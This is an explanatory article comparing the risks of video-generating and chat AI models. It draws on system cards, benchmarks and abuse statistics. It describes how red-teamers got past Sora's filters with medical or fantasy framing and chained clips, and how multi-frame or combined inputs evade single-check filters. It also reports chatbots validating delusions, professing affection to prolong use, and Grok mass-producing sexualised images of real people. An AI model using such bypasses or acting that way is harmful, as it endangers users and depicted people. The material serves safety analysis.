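# Is a video-generating AI model more hazardous than a chat model? How developers compare risk across kinds of output

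## What is being compared when a video model is set beside a chat model?

AI models differ in modality, the kind of material they take in or put out, such as text, images, audio or video. A chat model is a language model offered as a conversational assistant, like the models behind ChatGPT. A video model, such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo 3, mainly produces moving images, now usually with sound. Both can cause harm, for example if a chat model helps someone write malicious code or a video model puts a real person's face into a scene that never took place. Before releasing a model, the developer decides how thoroughly to test it, which requests to block and who may use it. Those decisions depend on how dangerous the developer considers that kind of model compared with others.

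Developers publish documents about one model at a time and hardly ever rank a video model directly against a chat model in them. A reader who wants that comparison has to assemble it from partial statements the developers made for other purposes, taking care to identify exactly what is being compared.

### How the two kinds of model produce their output

Video models and chat models both use deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks by more than 100 experts, describes the basic structure as layers of simple connected units, with a number called a weight on each connection. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets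 the model give more importance to the parts of the input that matter most for the task.

A chat model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the user's question and its own reply so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …, each conditional on the tokens before it. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, then train it further to answer helpfully and to decline certain requests.

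Video models have mostly worked by diffusion. The *Sora System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that Sora starts with a clip that looks like static and removes the noise over many steps. In the standard training method, developers mix random noise ε into a real clip x to get √a · x + √(1−a) · ε, where a ranges from almost 1 (nearly clean) to almost 0 (nearly pure static). The model is given this noisy clip with a caption and trained to estimate the noise. To generate a new video, it starts from static instead of a noisy version of a real clip, and uses the user's prompt as the caption. At each step it estimates the noise and part of that estimate is removed, which gradually changes the static towards a clip that fits the prompt.

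Sora does this on a compressed form of the video, which it cuts into "patches" that each cover a small area over a short stretch of time. Like a language model, Sora uses a transformer, with patches in place of tokens. According to Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), Veo 3 applies diffusion to compressed video and compressed sound.

A developer can train a chat model to write refusals, but a model that produces only video can't reply in text. Apart from the filtering of training data, most of the technical safeguards that OpenAI listed for Sora were outside the video model. They included classifiers (models that sort material into allowed and forbidden) for prompts and uploads, a customised version of GPT that looked for deceptive content, lists of blocked words, and further classifiers for the finished clip. Because a video takes at least a few seconds to generate, OpenAI could run some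 of these checks during that time without slowing the service.

### Model, system and product

The word "Sora" has referred to a model, a system and a product. The model is the trained network alone. The system is the model together with its filters, watermarks and other safeguards. The product is the system in use, with its users, age limits and perhaps a public feed.

OpenAI's tests of Sora 2 separate the model from the system. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company collected thousands of prompts written to elicit forbidden material and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies where the released version might refuse. OpenAI then ran the results through the filters it meant to use in public and measured how much harmful material they blocked and how much harmless material they wrongly stopped. These two measurements apply to the system, although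 the clips came from the helpful-only model. They don't cover the product, an app in which people also had profiles, comments, messages and a feed. Google makes a similar division for Veo 3, with one set of evaluations run on the model and separate reviews for each application that uses it.

Whether a video model or a chat model is more hazardous can depend on the level at which they are compared. Suppose someone wants strangers to believe that a riot is under way in their city. Between the bare models, the video model looks worse, because it supplies footage while the chat model supplies only written claims. This assumes that people believe footage more readily than words, which would need evidence. Safeguards may reverse the order. Filters have little to catch in either case, because the same content can have legitimate uses. OpenAI gave a similar example in 2024, noting that a protest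 scene can be legitimate film-making but can become disinformation when someone presents it as a real current event. However, OpenAI specified a visible moving watermark for videos downloaded from the Sora 2 app, whereas a paragraph copied from a chat window normally carries no visible mark. Among people who know what the watermark means, the false text may well do more damage. At the product level the order can reverse again, because the Sora app came with a feed in which strangers watched one another's clips, whereas an ordinary chat has one reader.

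OpenAI did not make this comparison itself; the example combines its separate statements about Sora. It still shows that small decisions can matter a lot. After artists complained that the visible watermark interfered with their work, OpenAI let paying users of the first Sora download clips without it, which changed the system but not the model.

### Hazard, risk and what a comparison has to count

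A hazard is a way a model could cause harm, regardless of how likely or severe that harm is. Risk is the hazard weighted by its likelihood and severity. A model that can describe how to culture a dangerous pathogen presents a hazard even if no user ever asks it to. The risk depends on who asks, what they can do with the answer and how many people would suffer.

Developers also use two narrower notions, often without naming them. Marginal risk is what a model adds to the tools people already have. Google used this notion when it observed that Veo 3's deepfakes (realistic fabricated footage of people) were lower in quality than those from dedicated deepfake tools. Residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI acknowledged some for Sora 2, writing that harmful behaviour might still get past its layered protections. The two can differ because marginal risk also depends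 on what other tools can do. A model with weak filters may add little marginal risk if similar tools are common, and a well-filtered model may add a good deal if the little that gets through is available nowhere else.

Comparing the risk of two models requires four quantities: how often people attempt a given harm, how often an attempt succeeds, how severe one instance is, and how many people each instance reaches. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of expected harm, though the number of people reached affects the harm differently from case to case. Each additional viewer of a fraudulent clip is another possible victim. A sexual image of a real person made without consent has one main victim, and each additional viewer worsens the injury to that person.

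The number of attempts at misuse depends far more on the product than on the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, Sora's app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 its downloads had fallen by 45%. The number of people able to misuse it must have changed a great deal over those months, whether or not the model did. Some harm also occurs without any attempt at misuse. Google distinguishes deliberate misuse from failures during ordinary use, such as Veo 3 appearing to favour lighter skin tones when a prompt left race unspecified. Harms of this sort depend on how often people use the model, rather than how often they try to misuse it.

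Severity is the hardest to compare, partly because the evidence is of different kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists harms from AI-generated media, along with cybersecurity vulnerabilities, among those with robust empirical evidence. For other risks, particularly ones that may come with future capabilities, it says researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. So a comparison of video with chat will often set a frequent, documented harm beside a rarer one whose probability nobody has observed directly. Which looks worse would then depend on whether developers count only incidents or consider only worst cases.

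### Where developers write their judgements down

Most of the evidence about developers' views comes from a few kinds of document. One is the safety framework, which sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds one. The severe harms that a framework requires a company to measure are called its tracked categories. When OpenAI released the first Sora, its Preparedness Framework had four: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and the model's ability to act autonomously. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These frameworks remain largely voluntary.

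A model card accompanies a particular release. Google says its model cards summarise essential information about a model for developers, including its known limitations and the steps taken to address them, and that it may revise the cards later. A system card covers similar ground for the model and its safeguards together, usually with more detail on the safeguards. The names are only a rough guide to contents. For example, Google's model card for Veo 3 also mentions production filters and watermarking, which are part of the system.

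Many of the findings in these documents come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. For the first Sora, OpenAI gave outside testers in nine countries access from September to December 2024, and they tried more than 15,000 generations. They found that prompts with medical, science fiction or fantasy settings weakened the protections against sexual content until OpenAI added more. Some testers used the most worrying clip they had obtained as raw material for the next, and so reached forbidden content that no single prompt would have produced. Developers now automate part of this work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) reports both manual attacks by specialists from outside the development team and automated attacks on a larger scale.

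Red teaming can show that a failure is possible. It is much less useful for estimating how often real users will cause it, because testers are skilled and persistent and choose prompts intended to make the model fail.

### The two kinds of model are merging

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists language systems, video generators and AI agents as separate types of general-purpose AI, but the boundaries are getting harder to hold. A language model becomes an agent when it is given tools to act on computers, such as by running code or operating a browser, and it then presents hazards that a conversation alone does not. The report mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It would be a mistake to credit that result to a chat model that can only answer in words. The report also says that agents pose heightened risks because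 people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

Here, "chat model" means a language model in conversation, without tools of this kind. Results for agents are labeled as such. This narrower meaning keeps the comparison clean but leaves out much of what the companies now sell. For example, TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2* reported that ChatGPT subscribers got OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models in Work mode and in Codex, a programming tool, but not in Chat mode.

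Video models are also becoming more like chat models. Gemini Omni Flash, which Google released in May 2026, accepts text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Google DeepMind calls it "transformer-based" and does not mention diffusion. Users edit a clip through conversation, with each instruction building on the last. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, a user moves a violinist to a new setting and then asks for a camera angle over the player's shoulder. Google offers the model in its chat assistant, the Gemini app, and in YouTube and its film-making tool, Flow. It plans to add image and audio outputs.

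Omni counts as a video model here because video is its main output, but part of its risk resembles a chat model's. A filter that inspects one request at a time may miss a harmful result that a user reaches through several innocent-looking edits, much as the Sora testers did with their staged clips. For now, Google has withheld the ability to change what people say in an existing video.

Separate models can also work together inside one service. Higgsfield AI sells tools for making video advertisements. OpenAI's *Higgsfield AI ships new video features in a day with GPT-6 Astra*, a promotional account of a customer, gives "Take my top-performing ad and generate 100 new variations" as a typical request. A language model supports that work. If someone used such a service to produce a hundred versions of a fraudulent advertisement, an investigator would learn little by asking whether the chat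 model or the video model had caused the harm.

### The closure of Sora

Much of the published material on video models concerns Sora, which OpenAI has withdrawn. The company announced the decision on March 24, 2026. Axios reported that it covered the app, the website and the API, which let other companies' software call the model. The web and app versions closed on April 26, and OpenAI's help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists September 24 as the closing date for the API.

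Sora's closure is poor evidence about the risk of video models in either direction. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the alarm over realistic deepfakes and non-consensual images, and the crackdown on clips of public figures after protests from family estates and an actors' union. But OpenAI said it closed Sora to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing power, of which Sora consumed a great deal.

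OpenAI does not appear to have offered the public a full video generator since. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks about giving a film startup access to the model. It was unclear whether the startup would get the weights, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). This matters for safety because anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the original filters. The parties had not reached an agreement as of October 13, according to Infobae's *Hollywood sería el próximo destino de Sora* (2026). The closest thing to a successor is a feature that OpenAI announced on November 4 in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which lets ChatGPT users make animated GIFs, which are short, silent loops.

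The two Sora system cards are still among the fuller accounts of how a developer judged a video model. Their age matters little for that purpose, because they record what OpenAI thought and tested in 2024 and 2025. They don't show how many people a video model reaches today, and the services still running, including Google's, are a better source for that.

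## Which harms come from video, which from chat, and which from both?

Few harms are specific to one modality. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) found no broad area of risk in multimodal systems that text systems lacked. The same kind of harm can take different forms, however. A chat model can defame someone in a paragraph, while a video model can generate footage of that person appearing to say something damaging. In this section, a harm "comes from video" if video is its main route, even if text can also cause it.

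Developers can compare harms by asking who suffers, whether the output is itself the harm or only a means to it, how fast the harm follows, and whether anyone can undo it. Those who suffer may be the user, a third person whom the output depicts, or the public. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, similarly distinguishes people who are the subject of an AI system, people who interact with it, and people who suffer because of it. A sexual video of a real person wrongs that person as soon as it exists, while malicious code does nothing until someone runs it. Speed and reversibility determine how much a developer can still do after a mistake.

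### Harms that come mainly from video

A likeness is the recognisable face, body or voice of a real person. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the misuse of likenesses by whether the person is real or invented, whether the depiction is static or interactive, and what the maker does with it. A fake picture of a celebrity in a country she has never visited is "appropriated likeness". A fake celebrity that takes action in her name is "impersonation". *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) adds a distinction between harm from what a picture shows and harm from its context, such as when someone presents an invented protest scene as news.

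The harm from non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material depends much less on context. Marchal and colleagues gave each its own category, partly because company policies generally forbid making such material, whatever the maker does with it. Someone who makes a sexual video of a colleague wrongs her even if he never shows it to anyone, and if it spreads she can never be sure that every copy is gone. *VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for video models, counts any depiction that sexualises or endangers children, whether or not a real child can be identified. One company's safeguards also can't eliminate the hazard. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a few models with openly released weights have become the dominant tools for making photorealistic intimate video without consent.

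False evidence does harm by changing what people believe. Weidinger and colleagues cite a generated still image, widely shared on Twitter, that led news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon and briefly pushed down the US stock market. A video model can fabricate the same kind of event with movement and sound. News outlets can correct a false report within hours, but they can't undo what people did while they believed it. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) separates fabricated events from "contextual distortion", in which someone reframes real footage with overlays, selective edits or deceptive narration. Distortion requires little or no video generation, and a chat model could write the narration.

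Impersonation fraud has two victims, the person who pays and the person whose face or voice is used. In a December 2024 notice, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) described criminals generating video for live calls with supposed executives or police officers, as well as believable clips of public figures. A victim can lose money within a single call and may not recover it. The CFTC, a US financial regulator, warns in *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud* that a phone app or free software can change a caller's face during a video chat. A generator such as Veo 3 is poorly suited to this because it makes finished clips from prompts. Much live-call fraud is therefore weak evidence about the risks of the kind of model that Google and OpenAI have released, though prerecorded fake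 celebrity endorsements are more relevant.

Graphic content harms the people who see it, sometimes including users who didn't want it. *Veo*, Google's technical report on Veo 3, gives the example of someone who asks for a video of a civil conflict and gets extreme gore. A written answer to the same request could also be gruesome, but Weidinger and colleagues think violent or sexual content has a greater "shock factor" in images than in text.

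The last of these harms can occur without a model producing anything. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim that a genuine recording is synthetic. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of people in court dismissing real audiovisual evidence, such as footage of a human rights violation. The victims include people who need the recording as proof, and the public loses a way to settle disputes. No filter on a particular model would prevent this harm, and it is hard to say how much of it to attribute to any one release.

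### What motion, sound and time add to a still image

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *T2VSafetyBench*, drew up twelve categories of risk for video from company policies and a survey of safety practitioners. Most of them, such as gore, discrimination and misuse of public figures, would suit still images just as well. (The published abstract of *T2VSafetyBench* gives a later count of 14 in four groups.) The category they consider unique to video is "temporal risk", where each frame looks harmless but the sequence doesn't. It has three forms:

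- In sequential action risk, the frames show harmless moments of an action that is unacceptable as a whole.
- In dynamic variation risk, an object changes into something else over time, and the change carries the harmful content.
- In coherent contextual risk, elements such as subtitles become harmful when a viewer links them across the clip.

One example from Miao and colleagues is a billboard in Times Square that shows two letters and then two more, which together spell an obscenity. The example is mild, but a filter that checks one frame at a time would also miss a serious message split up this way. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge several frames together, one from each second of video, but this could still miss something that happens between samples.

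They also noticed that weaker models sometimes looked safer because they couldn't depict an abstract idea or a meaningful sequence. If so, temporal risk should grow as video models improve, even if their filters don't get worse.

Movement and gestures in a video could also reinforce bias by exaggerating aspects of someone's identity, as Google points out. For example, a video could give a person a mocking walk, which a still image can't show.

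In a video with sound, a voice may identify someone as surely as a face does, and the soundtrack can change the meaning of the pictures. Weidinger and colleagues describe an innocuous video of a military exercise that becomes misinformation when the soundtrack describes an invasion. OpenAI said in *Creating with Sora safely* (dated March 23, 2026, by Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*) that it had tightened its policies relative to image generation because of Sora's greater realism, motion and audio. It checked transcripts of the speech as well as the frames. A reviewer who saw both the transcript and the pictures would catch the false account of an invasion, but the transcript wouldn't reveal a cloned voice, because it records only the words.

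### How harmless inputs make a harmful clip

Many video models accept a picture along with the written prompt, so ordinary pictures and an ordinary request can produce a misleading video. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who supplies photographs of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of the two people hugging. The resulting clip shows real politicians doing something they never did, and viewers may take it for news.

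SafeGen-Bench contains 392 pairs of a starting picture and a prompt, in ten categories of harm. Ma and colleagues tested filters that checked only the text or only the picture, and reported an 80% failure rate across seven of the categories.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition. Suppose a request combines n kinds of input, k of which would be harmful alone. If k = n, every input is harmful and the case is "full harm". If k is between 0 and n, harmless material surrounds the harmful part and the case is "diluted harm". If k = 0, the harm appears only when the inputs are combined and the case is "composed harm". The hug is a composed harm with n = 2. A model that accepts text, images, audio and video can receive 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 combinations of two or more kinds. Four separate filters, one for each kind, would never examine any of those combinations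 as a whole.

A prompt and the video it produces can also be offensive together when neither is offensive alone. Google's example is the prompt "image of a pig" paired with a video of a person from a marginalised group. To catch such cases, Google used a classifier that looks at both the prompt and the video.

Even when everything is viewed together, a clip's purpose can be unclear. A clip of two rivals hugging, for example, could be satire or a false report of an alliance. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through Sora's likeness feature. That rule would have blocked the clip without anyone having to guess the user's purpose, but it would also have blocked it as satire.

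Chat models that accept pictures have a version of this problem. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) notes that models that read images can fail when the unsafe question is inside the picture. For this problem, the number of kinds of input a model accepts matters as much as the kind of output it produces.

### Harms that come mainly from chat

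The most severe harms from chat models come from help with weapons and cyberattacks. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists both under malicious use. In both cases, the harm comes from what someone does with the text. Someone who has instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, skill and time, so others have a chance to intervene, but deaths from an attack are permanent. Malicious code can work within minutes of being written. An organisation may be able to restore its systems afterwards, but it can't recall stolen data.

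Advice can cause harm even when nobody means any. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, mention a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down. They didn't know whether the advice was wrong, but classified the case as if it was. They also found cases in which false information reached a court because a model invented it and the user didn't check it. The user is usually harmed first, but in a lawsuit the client can be harmed too.

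A long conversation can cause harm that is hard to find in any single reply. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes responses that are benign individually but together reinforce a delusion. This resembles temporal risk in video, except that the sequence may last for weeks and the user helps write it. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the chatbot amplifies early signs of vulnerability instead of helping the user reconnect with reality. To test for this, the researchers built 677 conversation histories from transcripts and measured how models continued them.

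*Lost in Delusion* (2026) isolates one part of the mechanism. The researchers used 40 real case reports to create 30 artificial personas, whose beliefs involved a sentient AI, emotional dependence or a spiritual mission. They paired each delusional conversation with a similar one without a delusion. In the paper's illustration, a model intervenes when a user expresses plain distress, but validates self-harm as meaningful when the same distress comes with a delusion. The pairing is good evidence that delusional framing affects the model's response, although an artificial persona can't show what a real person would have done next.

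Emotional dependence develops more slowly still. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that every participant's chatbot had claimed romantic feelings or strong friendship. Conversations with certain statements of this kind were about twice as long as those without them. This doesn't prove that the statements prolonged the conversations, since talking for longer may itself draw them out, and the sample wasn't representative. Still, a model that answers at any hour and professes affection gives a lonely user a reason to return, even if no single message breaks a rule.

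Agents also pose the hazard of unauthorised action. A chat model may suggest deleting a folder, but an agent can delete it and so cause the harm directly. Some actions are easier to undo than others. Backups may restore a deleted folder, but no one can take back a private message sent to the wrong person.

### Harms that come from both

Hate, extremism, persuasion, fraud and bias can come from either video or chat. Hateful text and hateful video both harm the group they target as soon as one of its members sees them. Extremist material usually does harm indirectly, by recruiting people or encouraging violence, and may take months to have an effect. A persuasive video can give thousands of people the same experience, whereas a chat model can answer one person's objections in turn. Experiments are needed to determine which persuades better.

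Fraudsters use text or video, whichever is convenient. Marchal and colleagues list two tactics that depend on volume more than realism: automating the work to reach more people, and tailoring it to particular targets. Text is well suited to both. Video lets fraudsters show a person making the claim.

Bias takes different forms in video and chat because images have to show details that text can leave open or describe in several ways. Weidinger and colleagues use the example of a wedding, which a picture can't show without choosing clothes, objects and a culture. A video model has to choose even more, including how everyone moves. Google tested Veo 3 for this kind of bias by generating 16 videos for each of 140 professions and sorting the people by perceived skin tone, age and gender. In chat, bias can also appear as worse answers for some users, such as those who write in a language other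 than English.

### The harms side by side

The entries for speed and reversibility are inferred from the mechanisms, not measured. "Fraud" in the last group means fraud that doesn't imitate a real person.

| Mainly from | Harm | Who suffers | Harm itself or a means? | How fast | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Misuse of likeness | Person depicted | Either, depending on context | When others see it | Partly; copies remain |
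| Video | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Person depicted | Harm itself | At creation; worse with sharing | No |
| Video | Sexual abuse material involving children | Any real child depicted | Harm itself | At creation; worse with sharing | No |
| Video | False evidence of events | Public; anyone falsely accused | Means | Minutes to days | Beliefs partly; actions often not |
| Video | Impersonation for fraud | Person deceived; person imitated | Means | Minutes to days | Sometimes, if the money is recoverable |
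| Video | Graphic content | Viewer, who may be the user | Harm itself | At once | Distress may fade |
| Video | Doubt about genuine footage | Public; people who need proof | Neither; no output needed | Months to years | With difficulty |
| Chat | Help with weapons | Public | Means | Weeks to years | No, once people die |
| Chat | Help with cyberattacks | Organisations; public | Means | Minutes to months | Systems often; stolen data no |
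| Chat | Harmful advice | User; sometimes others | Means | When someone acts on it | Depends on the act |
| Chat | Worsening of a crisis | User | The conversation as a whole | Hours to months | Sometimes; not after a death |
| Chat | Emotional dependence | User | The conversation as a whole | Weeks to months | Possibly, over time |
| Chat (agents) | Unauthorised action | User; third parties | Harm itself | Seconds to hours | Depends on what it changed |
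| Both | Hate | Targeted group | Harm itself | When someone sees it | Partly |
| Both | Extremism | Public; recruits | Means | Weeks to years | With difficulty |
| Both | Persuasion | Audience; public | Means | Minutes to months | Partly |
| Both | Fraud | Person deceived | Means | Hours to months | Sometimes |
| Both | Bias | Groups the model misrepresents or serves badly | Either | At once, then cumulative | In later versions; past effects remain |

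Video mostly endangers people who never chose to use the model. Chat can harm its users and, less often, the public. Li and colleagues found a similar division when they sorted reported incidents by kind of output. Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, was a prevalent cause of failure for text, while malicious use was the most prevalent cause for every other kind of output. But their databases define an incident as a single event. Emotional dependence and doubt about genuine footage build up gradually, so such records will tend to omit them, whichever kind of output causes them.

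### Three hard cases

An image can contain written technical instructions. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took biology and cybersecurity tests designed for language models and had its image models write their answers inside pictures. Graders marked the final answers as they would have marked text. OpenAI also applied precautionary biological safeguards. A recipe for a weapon is as useful in a picture as in text, so it should count as help with weapons even when an image model produces it. The same would apply to a video model that could write legibly. Google found that Veo 3 was still poor at generating text and called that skill necessary for many kinds of misuse. Part of the difference between video and chat therefore depends on this limitation, which developers are trying to remove.

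A live call with a cloned voice has no picture and may involve no chat model. The U.S. Army's *FBI warns against misuse of artificial intelligence* quotes the FBI on two versions, a "call from the CEO" that leads a finance officer to transfer money and a call that convinces someone that a relative is in danger. By mechanism these calls are impersonation for fraud, so they fit that row of the table, but they don't fit the "video" column. Whether chat adds to the hazard depends on how the criminal produces the speech. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* lists both speech-to-speech conversion and speech generated from text. With conversion, the criminal speaks and the software changes only how the voice sounds. If a language model writes the replies and another program speaks them, part of the hazard comes from chat, and one criminal could run many calls at once.

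A harm can also come from both kinds of model together, as when a chat model writes the script for a fraudulent video that another model generates. The script might be an ordinary sales pitch and the clip might show an ordinary presenter, but the investment doesn't exist. Neither developer sees the whole scheme. Real schemes already have several parts. In July 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warned of criminals who pose as FBI staff to cheat previous victims again, using AI-generated promotional videos and fake websites that collect personal details.

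When a fraudster uses both a chat model and a video model, counting the harm once under each would exaggerate the total. It seems better to ask what the fraudster would lose without each one. A fraudster making a single advertisement can write the script unaided but may struggle to find a presenter, so the video model contributes more. If the scheme needs a thousand versions in twenty languages, writing becomes the larger job and the chat model contributes more. Because the answer depends on the scheme, the table lists fraud both as a video harm and as a shared one.

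### Comparison with a published taxonomy

Weidinger and colleagues offer the most useful comparison. They use a single list of harms for all modalities, with examples from each, and classify existing safety tests by modality. The list covers six areas of harm, which are representation and toxicity, misinformation, information and safety, malicious use, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

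Their list and the table cover much of the same content but group it differently. They put non-consensual use of a likeness in the same area as overreliance on a model because both affect a person's autonomy or integrity. The table separates them because the first harms someone other than the user and the second harms the user, so a developer would need different safeguards for each. They also list child abuse imagery under toxic content, alongside profanity. This grouping makes sense because both violate community standards, but it hides a very large difference in severity.

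The taxonomy also includes leaks of personal data, use of artists' work without consent, environmental damage and poor conditions for the workers who label data. These harms come largely from how a company builds and runs a model, so comparing them would require a separate look at training data, energy use and labour.

The 2023 list by Weidinger and colleagues is dated in its coverage of agents. It defines harms to autonomy broadly enough to include systems that circumvent meaningful human control, but none of the detailed entries in that area describes a model taking an unauthorised action. Weidinger and colleagues also found no safety tests for video output in their 2023 literature search. *T2VSafetyBench* appeared in 2024, and researchers now test video models for combinations of inputs that Weidinger and colleagues could only describe.

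## What do the records of actual harm show?

Most of the recorded harm from AI-made pictures and video is sexual, and most of the victims are women and girls. For chat, the main evidence is lawsuits over individual deaths and OpenAI's estimates of how many of its users are in crisis. These records count different things, such as files, reports, users and legal claims, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

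### Abuse material involving children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. Its analysts assess files against UK law, which treats an AI image like a photograph if it could pass for one. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports 3,443 realistic AI videos for 2025, about 5% of the illegal videos the analysts confirmed. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 AI still images, about 1% of the illegal stills.

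The headline figure in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) combines images and videos. The IWF reported 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. That implies about 7,000 in 2024, of which only 13 were videos. If the IWF used the same criteria in both years, the number of still images fell by about a third while videos rose more than 260-fold.

| Realistic AI material assessed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
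|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,000 (inferred) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not included in the half-year figures |

The 2026 figure comes from bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the figure covers only still images. Still images therefore passed their 2025 total in six months, but the half-year figures don't show whether video kept growing.

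The AI videos were also more severe than the AI stills. The IWF's analysts put 65% of the videos in Category A, the most serious of three legal categories, compared with 23% of the stills. Material made without AI showed a similar gap, with 43% of videos and 15% of stills in Category A. In both formats, AI material was about one and a half times as likely as non-AI material to be in Category A. The figures are therefore evidence of greater severity in AI material generally, and don't show that video generation makes the material disproportionately worse.

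The IWF counts files rather than children. It says that some children appear repeatedly and that some creators make large sets of images of one child. The count includes only files that reached the IWF's analysts, so it doesn't measure how much material exists. Analysts may now be missing some AI material, because many AI images have lost the polished look that used to make them recognizable. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) describes analysts' growing difficulty in telling synthetic images from photographs.

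The figures also don't show which models were responsible. The IWF describes websites without safeguards that turn a single picture of a child into an abuse video, and people who share models built to depict known victims. Little of this can be attributed to services such as Veo or Sora, which filter what users request. It is therefore stronger evidence about what video generation makes possible than about the products that large developers release.

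In the United States, companies and the public send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. A report can be linked to AI without a model having produced anything:

- More than 200,000 of the 2025 reports had too little information to show how anyone had used AI.
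- More than 145,000 concerned users who used AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file, without a text prompt.
- More than 30,000 concerned users who uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse material with a prompt.
- More than 12,000 concerned material that companies had found in training data.
- More than 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material.
- More than 3,000 concerned other uses, including exploitation through chat.

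NCMEC previously gave a 2025 total of 1.5 million AI-linked reports. Amazon had submitted 1.1 million of them, none with actionable information, and leaving these out reduced the total by almost three quarters. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 21.3 million reports of all kinds received that year, so the AI-linked share was 7% with Amazon's reports and 2% without them.

Companies also leave much AI-generated material unlabeled. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had marked only about 11,000. Neither figure separates images from video.

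NCMEC's most useful figure for comparing victims is much smaller. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom it calls direct victims of AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This is a minimum because it includes only identified children.

Report Remove, a British service that works to block explicit images of under-18s, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked or manipulated a picture of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

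### The Grok images

The largest documented episode involved still images made through a chatbot. Grok, the chat model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter photographs of real people and it would post the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), traces the surge in Grok's image posts to December 31, 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

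Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. They include the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, and AI Forensics, a research group whose results appear in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

| Who counted | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models with some manual checks | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
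| CCDH | December 29 – January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | December 25 – January 1 | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |

The percentages differ partly because the definitions do. The CCDH counted images of anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH's sample contained 12,995 such images. The CCDH applied their share of the sample to an estimated 4.6 million images to reach about three million. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and reached 1.8 million over nine days.

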